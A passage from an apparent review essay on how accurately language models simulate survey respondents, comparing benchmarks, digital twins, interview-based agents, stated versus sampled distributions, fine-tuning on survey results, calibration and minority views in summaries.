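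A benchmark without such a baseline is hard to interpret. In *SocioBench*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 14 models simulate 5,000 people from the International Social Survey Programme, which covers more than 30 countries, using profiles with over 40 attributes. The models averaged between 33% and 39% correct, compared with 22% for random guesses. But beating random guesses is easy when people's answers cluster on a few options. On the General Social Survey, for example, random guesses get 35% right and the most common answer gets 59%, according to a study of interviewed Americans described below. Always giving the most common answer might have matched or beaten the SocioBench models, but we can't tell from the published scores. The models were also fairly old. Larger ones did slightly better, with Qwen2.5 scoring 33.4% at seven billion parameters and 37.2% at 72 billion.

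All these baselines require real answers to the same questions. A company that wants to ask a new question has no such answers, so a model that is less accurate than these baselines could still be the best way available to predict the responses. But the results do rule out the idea that the model's accuracy comes from inferring what a particular person thinks.

### A good average with no individual signal

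Statisticians have another way to measure individual signal, which is to ask how much a model's guesses would help a pollster. Suppose a pollster has interviewed 200 people and has a model's guess for each of them, plus guesses for many thousands of others. If the 200 happen to be unusually conservative, the model's guesses for them should also be more conservative than its guesses for everyone else, and the pollster can correct for it:

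corrected average = average of the 200 real answers + λ × (model's average for everyone − model's average for the 200)

The weight λ depends on how the model's guesses and the real answers vary together from person to person:

best λ = covariance of real answers and guesses ÷ variance of guesses

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. If the guesses are no higher for people who really support a policy than for people who oppose it, λ is 0 and the pollster should ignore the model.

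In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) calculated this weight for 133 questions from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, using guesses from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weight was zero for 40 questions (30%). In a second dataset, with guesses from GPT-4o, it was zero for 26 of 68 questions. On polarised subjects such as vote choice, Ukraine and Gaza, the model often guessed the same answer for nearly every respondent.

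The weight has little to do with ordinary accuracy. A model that guessed the exact national average for every respondent would get a weight of 0. A model that guessed two points too high for every respondent would get a weight of 1, because the pollster could subtract the error.

Where the weight was above zero, the guesses were usually weak predictors of the answers. When Ye and Yoganarasimhan spread the interviews evenly over the questions, using the guesses reduced the squared error of the estimates by 1.5% in the election study and 3.6% in the other dataset. Since the reduction is roughly the square of the correlation between guesses and answers, these figures imply typical correlations of about 0.12 and 0.19.

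### Digital twins in 19 studies

Digital twins replace the few demographic facts with a lot of information about one real person. In *Database Report*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected answers to more than 500 questions from 2,058 Americans, who took nearly two and a half hours on average. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and risk, and classic experiments on biased judgement.

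In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used these answers to build a twin of each person with GPT-4.1. They then ran 19 preregistered studies on the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes, including willingness to share a news article, attitudes to hiring algorithms and views on extra fees. Many of the studies were new, so their results couldn't have been in the model's training data.

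The correlation between the twins' answers and those of their human counterparts averaged 0.20 across the 164 outcomes and was positive for 157 of them. So the twins' answers contained some information about individuals, but a correlation of 0.20 means they accounted for only about 4% of the variance in people's answers. Correlations were even lower for political outcomes.

The researchers also measured accuracy by dividing the average error by the length of the scale and subtracting the result from one. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. Simulated respondents given only 14 demographic facts did about as well as the full twins. The extra information also didn't improve estimates of the population's average answer. Those estimates were off by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from asking eight to ten people.

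Extra information about respondents can improve correlation much more than accuracy. On a measure of feeling a lack of control, simulated answers based on demographics alone correlated with the real ones at 0.11, while those from full twins correlated at 0.56. The full twins' answers reflected differences between people much better, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Most people's real answers lay close together, so a guess near the middle was already accurate for nearly everyone.

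A correlation of 0.20 is less poor than it looks, because many of these outcomes are hard to predict by any method. Peng and colleagues trained a standard machine-learning program on the same personal information, plus other participants' answers on the outcome being predicted. The program needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins, which had none to learn from, and its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650. The version of the study published in *Science Advances* in 2026 similarly found that the twins were only modestly more accurate than the underlying model with no personal information.

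### Agents built from interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford-led study, reached a much more encouraging result. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, asking for their life story and their views on society and following up on their answers. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

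The researchers gave a model each person's transcript and asked it to answer as that person. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, an earlier version of the paper, reports how well the agents matched people's answers as a percentage of how consistently those people repeated their own answers when retested. Agents built from interviews scored 83%, those built from survey answers 82%, those built from both 86%, and those built from demographics 74%. The current version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and has higher scores. The table shows how often the agents gave exactly the same answer as the person on 150 questions.

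| Basis for the prediction | Same answer | As a share of retest consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

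Always predicting the most common answer scores about 20 points below people's own consistency when retested. Simulations given demographics closed one point of that gap, those given an interview closed ten, and those given both the interview and survey answers closed 13 or 14. A simulation given demographics therefore scores 76% of retest consistency even though it is barely more accurate than always predicting the most common answer.

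Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, so they have a commercial interest in good results. But they designed the study and collected the data before founding it, and their paper reports failures as well as successes.

### How both results can hold

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 is 92% of 0.817, the consistency that the same people showed when they repeated some other tasks. The best interview-based agents also reached 92%, but a high score is easier to get on the twins' measure, which gives credit for near misses. Random answers reach 77% of retest consistency on that measure and 44% on the agents' measure, which gives no such credit. The agents also clearly beat a simulation based on demographics, and the twins didn't.

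The correlations also differ because the studies calculated them differently. The twin study checked, for each question, whether the twins' answers distinguished between people. Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study instead correlated each person's answers across questions. A simulation can score well on the interview study's measure without distinguishing between people, just as a single list of ratings can fit every society. In the personality results, for example, agents given only demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores on five traits, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as if every participant had been given the average score.

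Measurement explains only part of the difference, because the interviews did improve accuracy on the General Social Survey. They probably helped because the information was more closely related to the questions. A two-hour interview about family, work, faith and politics covers many of the survey's topics. The survey-based agents had the person's answers to all the other survey questions. The twins, by contrast, had to predict opinions about hiring algorithms from personality tests and reasoning puzzles.

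Park and colleagues' own results give some support to this explanation. Their participants also played five economic games, such as dividing a sum of money with a stranger, which have little to do with a life story. Agents built from the interviews predicted the participants' choices no better than agents given only demographics, and neither did better than guessing the average choice for everyone. So the interview study had the same disappointing result as the twin study when the task had little to do with the information the agents were given.

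The choice of model probably matters less. The twins ran on GPT-4.1, and Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5, without getting better results overall. In the earlier version of the interview study, well before Opus 5.5 existed, interviews already clearly outperformed demographics.

### What personal information changes

By the researchers' count, the interview transcripts contain the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions and give some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. The researchers had removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, but people mention things unprompted. If a model given only demographics gets 60% of those one in ten questions right, looking up the other answers in the transcripts could account for at most about four of the nine points that interviews add over demographics. The remaining points would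 have to come from inference, as when a model concludes that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

How people speak seems to matter little. Agents given bullet-point summaries instead of transcripts were right 68.7% of the time, and agents given a random fifth of the interview were right 67.1% of the time. Adding a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves to their demographic information did not improve accuracy, so personal information has to bear on the questions to help.

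Richer information also made the simulated sample more realistic as a whole:

| | Demographics | Interview and survey answers | Real people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

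Each of these errors shrank by roughly half, but none disappeared. When the simulations used only demographics, the simulated Americans' politics predicted their other opinions more than twice as strongly as among real people. The interviews supplied many of the opinions that didn't fit a person's politics.

These improvements are evidence that models can do more than answer from habit or a group's stereotype, since otherwise the interviews would have made no difference. The combined agents were also about as accurate as a conventional statistical program (72.6%) trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. The agents hadn't seen those answers, so they must have relied on the model's existing knowledge of which opinions and experiences go together.

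Park and colleagues compared each agent's answers with those of the real person and those of a generic simulation that had no information about the person. Agents with demographics matched the generic simulation more often than the real person, 75% of the time compared with 61%. Agents with interviews and survey answers matched the real person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64% of the time.

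Better models are unlikely to predict individuals' answers much more accurately from demographics. When the researchers trained a model on other participants' answers to the same questions, it reached 75.2% with interviews and surveys but only 62.2% with demographics. A model's failure to predict individuals from demographics is therefore weak evidence of a gap in what it has learned. By the same reasoning, a simulation built from demographics that matches 60% of people's answers is good evidence that the model has learned which answers are common among Americans, but hardly any evidence that it has learned who gives them.

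## Whether models know of disagreement they do not express

A model that answers "morally wrong" every time someone asks how Americans see abortion may lack the information that about half of them answer differently. Or it may have that information and still give the most common answer because the prompt asked for only one.

If a model lacks information about disagreement, that counts directly against the claim that it understands what people value, since no prompt can elicit knowledge it doesn't have. A model that knows of the disagreement but doesn't express it may still understand what people value, at least if understanding means being able to predict their judgements. Leaving the disagreement out is still a practical problem, because someone who asks once and gets one confident answer learns nothing about it. In intermediate cases, a model has learned that an issue is divisive but not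 how many people are on each side.

### Three ways to get a distribution

Researchers can ask a model the same question many times and count its answers, read the probability it gives each option, or ask it what percentage of people would choose each option. The first two methods should agree when the model replies with a single letter, because each reply is then a random draw from those probabilities. The third is a different task, in which the model describes a population instead of answering as a member of it.

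Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told a model how likely a biased coin was to land heads, then asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it gave to "H" and "T" were far from the ones in the prompt. It did much better when it wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the chance of heads. A model's option probabilities can therefore misrepresent a distribution it has just read, so they are poor evidence that it doesn't know a distribution.

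The researchers then had five models describe or simulate the opinions of groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a given country. The questions covered contested American issues, topics that divide countries, and interest in 235 well-known books. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real distributions, so lower is better:

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in a row | Option probabilities |
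| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.363 | | |

Judged by its option probabilities, GPT-4 seems to have less information than a program that gives every option an equal share. Its stated percentages show that this is wrong. Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap:

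gap = (distance when simulating ÷ distance when stating percentages) − 1

The gap between how accurately models described the distribution of answers and how accurately they simulated it ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Claude Opus. Some of this is sampling noise, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average. By a rough calculation, GPT-3.5's simulated answers would be about 0.31 away if it sampled faithfully from its own stated percentages, so noise explains nearly all of its gap. Claude Opus's would be about 0.25 away, but they were actually 0.325 away, so noise doesn't fully explain why it simulated the distribution less accurately than it described it.

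The stated percentages were far from perfect. On the American issues and the books, GPT-4's estimates had a distance of 0.204 from the real distributions, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers who guessed the same distributions. The models also seem to have lacked some information. Their simulated Democrats were "very unlikely" to read a given book 13% of the time, while the real figure was 33%. Showing the models a group's real answers about five similar books greatly reduced this error.

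These models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, also ran the comparison that Li and colleagues' data could not provide, between the same models before and after post-training. They used 59 Pew questions about the economy and asked about Americans as a whole and six groups. To simulate respondents, each model wrote free answers as if in an interview, and a second model sorted these into the survey's options. The figures are again total variation distances:

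| Model | Simulating, before post-training | Simulating, after | Stating percentages, before | Stating percentages, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made all three models much worse at simulating people, but their stated percentages changed little or improved. The post-trained Qwen model was more than twice as far from the survey when it simulated respondents as when it described them, so missing information can't be the main reason its simulated respondents were so uniform.

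Some of the variety in the earlier versions reflected real differences between groups, since these versions reproduced which groups differ most from one another better than the finished models did. The earlier versions shrank those differences to about 70% of their real size, while the finished models roughly doubled them.

Giving every option an equal share would score a distance of 0.271, which is a baseline for judging how much these small models had learned. The percentages stated by Qwen and the larger Olmo model were somewhat better than that, but the smaller Olmo model's were slightly worse. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.142, about half the baseline. Anthropic hasn't released a version of Opus 4.6 from before post-training, so nobody outside the company can check whether the model's ability to simulate people fell in the same way.

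### Options that nobody chooses

Simulated disagreement can disappear on questions that ask people to tick every answer that applies. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, tested this with panels of up to 500 simulated respondents, each described by four demographic attributes. His main results come from two American questions, on media use and recent life events, and a German one on the most important issues facing the country. Three to five models answered each question, which gave 128 pairs of a model and an answer option. In 66 of these pairs, no simulated respondent chose the option.

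Some of these options were common among real people. In the American survey, 22% of respondents had visited an emergency room, but two of the five models simulated no one who had. Immigration was a top issue for 23% of Germans, but in two of three models it was a top issue for none of the simulated Germans.

When Doudkin instead asked how likely each simulated person was to choose each option, none of the 128 averages was zero. A single answer above zero is enough to make an average nonzero, but the percentages were also closer to the survey results. After he scaled them to fit the German limit of two choices, their average error was 5.3 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for the ticked answers.

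If a model never chooses an option, that doesn't prove it lacks information about how often people do. For anyone with a 22% chance of having visited an emergency room, "no" is the best single guess, so a model could answer "no" every time even if it had the right probability.

Stated percentages have problems too. Before Doudkin scaled them, two models' figures for the German question added up to 620% and 760%. Real respondents chose 1.92 issues on average, so the total should have been about 192%. These models could estimate how the issues compared with one another, but their figures did not reflect the limit on how many issues each respondent could choose.

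Asking the models directly for the national percentages, without simulating respondents, gave an average error of 6.3 points. This was more accurate than the simulated respondents' ticked answers in all nine comparisons, so matching published totals doesn't show that a panel's members resemble real people. The models may also have seen the published totals in training, so Doudkin calculated unpublished results for three narrow American subgroups. The average error on these was 7.7 points for the better of the two panel formats and 7.5 for the direct estimate. Repeating the national figures for every subgroup gave an error of only 7.0, so the models' information about disagreement was no more useful for these subgroups than the national figures.

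Doudkin works for Minds AI Labs, which has a commercial interest in simulated panels. That interest is unlikely to explain his findings, because they undermine the way companies usually validate such products.

### Changing the model's role

A model's default answer can also leave out what it has learned about other countries. Wedgwood and colleagues compared the acting and forecasting prompts with a personalised one, in which the user only mentions being from a country. The table shows the average gap between the model's single answer and the population's distribution:

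| Model | Local language, no country | User is from the country | Model answers as someone from there | Model forecasts someone's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.341 | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.319 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.348 | 0.324 | 0.309 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.345 | 0.324 | 0.297 | 0.283 |

GPT-5.4 had information about these countries that it barely used when the user only said where they were from. As with requests for advice, that may be the right behaviour.

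Forecasting changed the answers more than the other prompts did, but the changes were not always improvements. Qwen3's forecasts differed from its English default answers almost as much as GPT-5.4's differed from its own, but they reduced the gap by only 0.034, compared with 0.073 for GPT-5.4. For Britain, Canada and the United States, about 40% of Qwen3's answers got worse and only a quarter improved. Gemini's figures are less certain because it gave a usable forecast for only 79% of the questions.

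These gains show that the models had some information about how countries differ. Because each prompt produced a single answer, the gains can't show whether a model could estimate how many Egyptians disagree with the usual Egyptian answer.

### Training on survey results

If a model has the information but expresses it badly, a little training might be enough to correct the expression. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven models on World Values Survey results from 46 countries. For each question and country, training adjusted the model's option probabilities r(k) towards the real shares p(k) by reducing

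penalty = Σ p(k) × log[p(k) ÷ r(k)]

As in ordinary text prediction, always giving the majority answer is a bad strategy under this penalty.

They tested the models on eight African countries and on questions about politics, none of which had appeared in training. They also replaced the country in each prompt with a random one, to see how much the name mattered. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B after post-training, using a score based on the Jensen-Shannon measure, where 1 is a perfect match:

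| Test | Untrained, option probabilities | Untrained, stated percentages | Trained, wrong country | Trained, right country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.728 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.735 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| New countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.747 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

On new questions about familiar countries, training raised the score from 0.585 to 0.777. But the untrained model reached 0.735 when it stated percentages, so more than three quarters of the apparent gain did not require training. Most of the improvement also remained when the prompt named the wrong country. Training seems to have taught the model mainly what survey distributions usually look like, and a little about particular countries.

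Scores on familiar questions improved much more, but a model can do well on these by learning how the other 46 countries answered. Cao and colleagues report that the natural baseline, the average of those countries' answers, scores only about 0.51. This is surprisingly low, since a worldwide average matched most countries better than DeepSeek-R1 did in an earlier comparison on the same survey. Until someone checks this baseline, the gain on familiar questions is weak evidence that the model learned about the new countries.

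On a separate Pew survey, the trained model's most likely option was the majority answer 56% of the time in ten familiar countries, up from 47% before training. With or without training, the models made countries look more alike than they are.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, applied the same kind of training to subgroups of Americans, using 3,229 Pew questions. They tested the results on Pew surveys about other topics and on the General Social Survey. For Llama 3 70B, the average Wasserstein distances were:

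| | Other Pew surveys | General Social Survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Untrained, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Trained | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of real people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training removed 41% of the avoidable error on the Pew surveys and 50% on the General Social Survey. The second result is more impressive, because a different institution wrote the questions. Suh and colleagues report that error also fell for subgroups left out of the training data. Learning how Americans' answers are typically distributed would account for some of this, since most subgroups answer most questions fairly similarly.

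A later test was less encouraging. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Suh and colleagues' dataset and had them simulate individuals' answers to two further Pew questions. The simulated averages were off by 45% on living standards and 33% on the Supreme Court, compared with 48% and 31% for models given only demographic descriptions. Two questions are too few to overturn the earlier result, but the results show that predicting subgroups' answer distributions more accurately doesn't guarantee better simulations of individuals.

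### Calibration and human samples

Researchers can also adjust a model's answers afterwards, without retraining it. The usual way to add variety is to raise the temperature T, a setting that makes unlikely answers more likely. On a numerical scale this can shift the average as well as the spread. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, avoid the shift with a second adjustment:

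new share(k) = r(k)^(1/T) × e^(β × k), rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%

Here k is the position on the scale, and β is whatever number keeps the average unchanged. Suppose a model gives nearly all its probability to the second point of a five-point scale. With T set to 2, the adjustment works like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
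| Original | 4% | 90% | 4% | 1% | 1% | 2.05 | 0.46 |
| Higher temperature only | 13% | 61% | 13% | 6% | 6% | 2.32 | 1.00 |
| Average restored | 19% | 65% | 10% | 3% | 2% | 2.05 | 0.81 |

Abels and colleagues applied this to World Values Survey questions in ten countries, after giving the models value profiles based on real respondents. They chose T for each question using only people's answers to the other questions, and the spread of the simulated answers then came close to the spread of people's answers.

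The adjustment did require an estimate of how much people usually disagree, which came from the survey. A single temperature setting contains no information about which questions are divisive. If the model is equally confident about adultery and abortion before the adjustment, it will be equally confident about both afterward.

Correction with a human sample relies even less on what the model has learned. Krsteski and colleagues used essentially the same formula as Ye and Yoganarasimhan to combine simulated answers with real ones from 100 people. They estimated average answers to the two Pew questions and average daily calorie intake. The average error fell from 35–86% to 3–5%, depending on how they produced the simulated answers.

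Most of that accuracy came from the 100 people. The weight λ, which sets how much the model's answers count in the formula, averaged 0.30 for living standards, 0.15 for calories and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. At 0.05, the corrected estimate is nearly the same as the average of the human answers. The simulated answers added about as much precision as one to seven extra respondents on average, and 14 in the best case.

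The correction also left the individual simulated answers as biased as before, and it didn't help every group. When the researchers applied one correction to everyone's simulated calorie intake, the error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

Doudkin found better evidence that a correction can draw on real knowledge. In 30 more American subgroups, the models' stated probabilities tended to rise and fall with the real shares but were too high or too low overall. He estimated one correction per option from ten subgroups with known answers, then applied these corrections to the others. The average error fell from 6.1 to 4.4 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 5.1 to 2.8 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Using the national figures as the estimate for every subgroup gave an average error of 4.9 points.

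Every subgroup received the same correction, so the remaining differences between subgroups came from the model, which must have learned something about how the subgroups differ. The result is provisional because Doudkin designed the analysis after seeing his first results and chose subgroups that differed widely.

### What models store about countries

Researchers can also look for this information inside a model. As a model processes a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers, called its internal state, which determine the next word. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) recorded this state just before three models began to answer questions about manners in 75 countries. One question was whether an Indonesian host should open a gift straight away.

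They averaged the models' internal states for each country and measured how far apart the countries were. They then compared these distances with the differences in people's survey answers for the 43 countries in the World Values Survey. The correlations were 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.28 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.52 for Qwen 3.5 27B. The models therefore tended to have similar internal states for countries with similar values, but the relationship was weak in the two smaller models. The comparison is indirect, because the scenarios concerned manners and the survey mostly concerns values. Each country also had its own scenarios, so some of the similarity may come from the scenarios instead of the countries.

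A second experiment tested whether a wrong answer means that the model lacks the information. When the prompt named only the country, between 58% and 75% of the models' written advice followed the local norm. When the prompt also stated a false norm, such as that Indonesians open gifts immediately, this fell to between 16% and 43%. The researchers then stopped two of the models, Llama and Gemma, from using the false statement while answering. Llama's share of correct answers rose from 18% to 58% and Gemma's from 14% to 67%, about the same as when the prompt had no false norm.

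The false statement had overridden the models' information without erasing it. Blocking a sentence has much the same effect as deleting it from the prompt, so this result is less surprising than it sounds. Still, it is a clear case of a model's answer understating what the model has learned.

The scenarios assign each country one correct norm. They can show that a model distinguishes Indonesia from Australia, but not that it can estimate, even roughly, how many Indonesians would open the gift immediately.

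### Minority views in the prompt

When a model summarizes public comments, the dissenting views are in its prompt, so missing information can't explain why it leaves them out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 1,000 written opinions from Americans about tariff policy and another 1,000 about how AI is changing people's lives. A small model trained on people's ratings of such summaries scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion.

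To identify minority opinions, the researchers asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans, and also used a program to find opinions with unusual content. The two methods mostly picked out different people. For example, someone who was unsure about tariffs thought they were in the minority, although many others had written the same thing. Someone who made the unusual argument that tariffs restart conversations about race did not think their view differed from that of most Americans.

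Summaries represented both kinds of minority opinion less well. For people who considered themselves a minority, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For minority opinions the program picked out, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

The gaps are modest, and the scoring model may have contributed to them. Its ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48, and it may have been worse at recognising unusual arguments. A fair summary should also give less space to a view that one person in a thousand holds. But uncertainty about tariffs was common, and a good summary would include it. A stricter test would ask the model to report how many people held each view, then compare its figures with a count of the opinions in the prompt.
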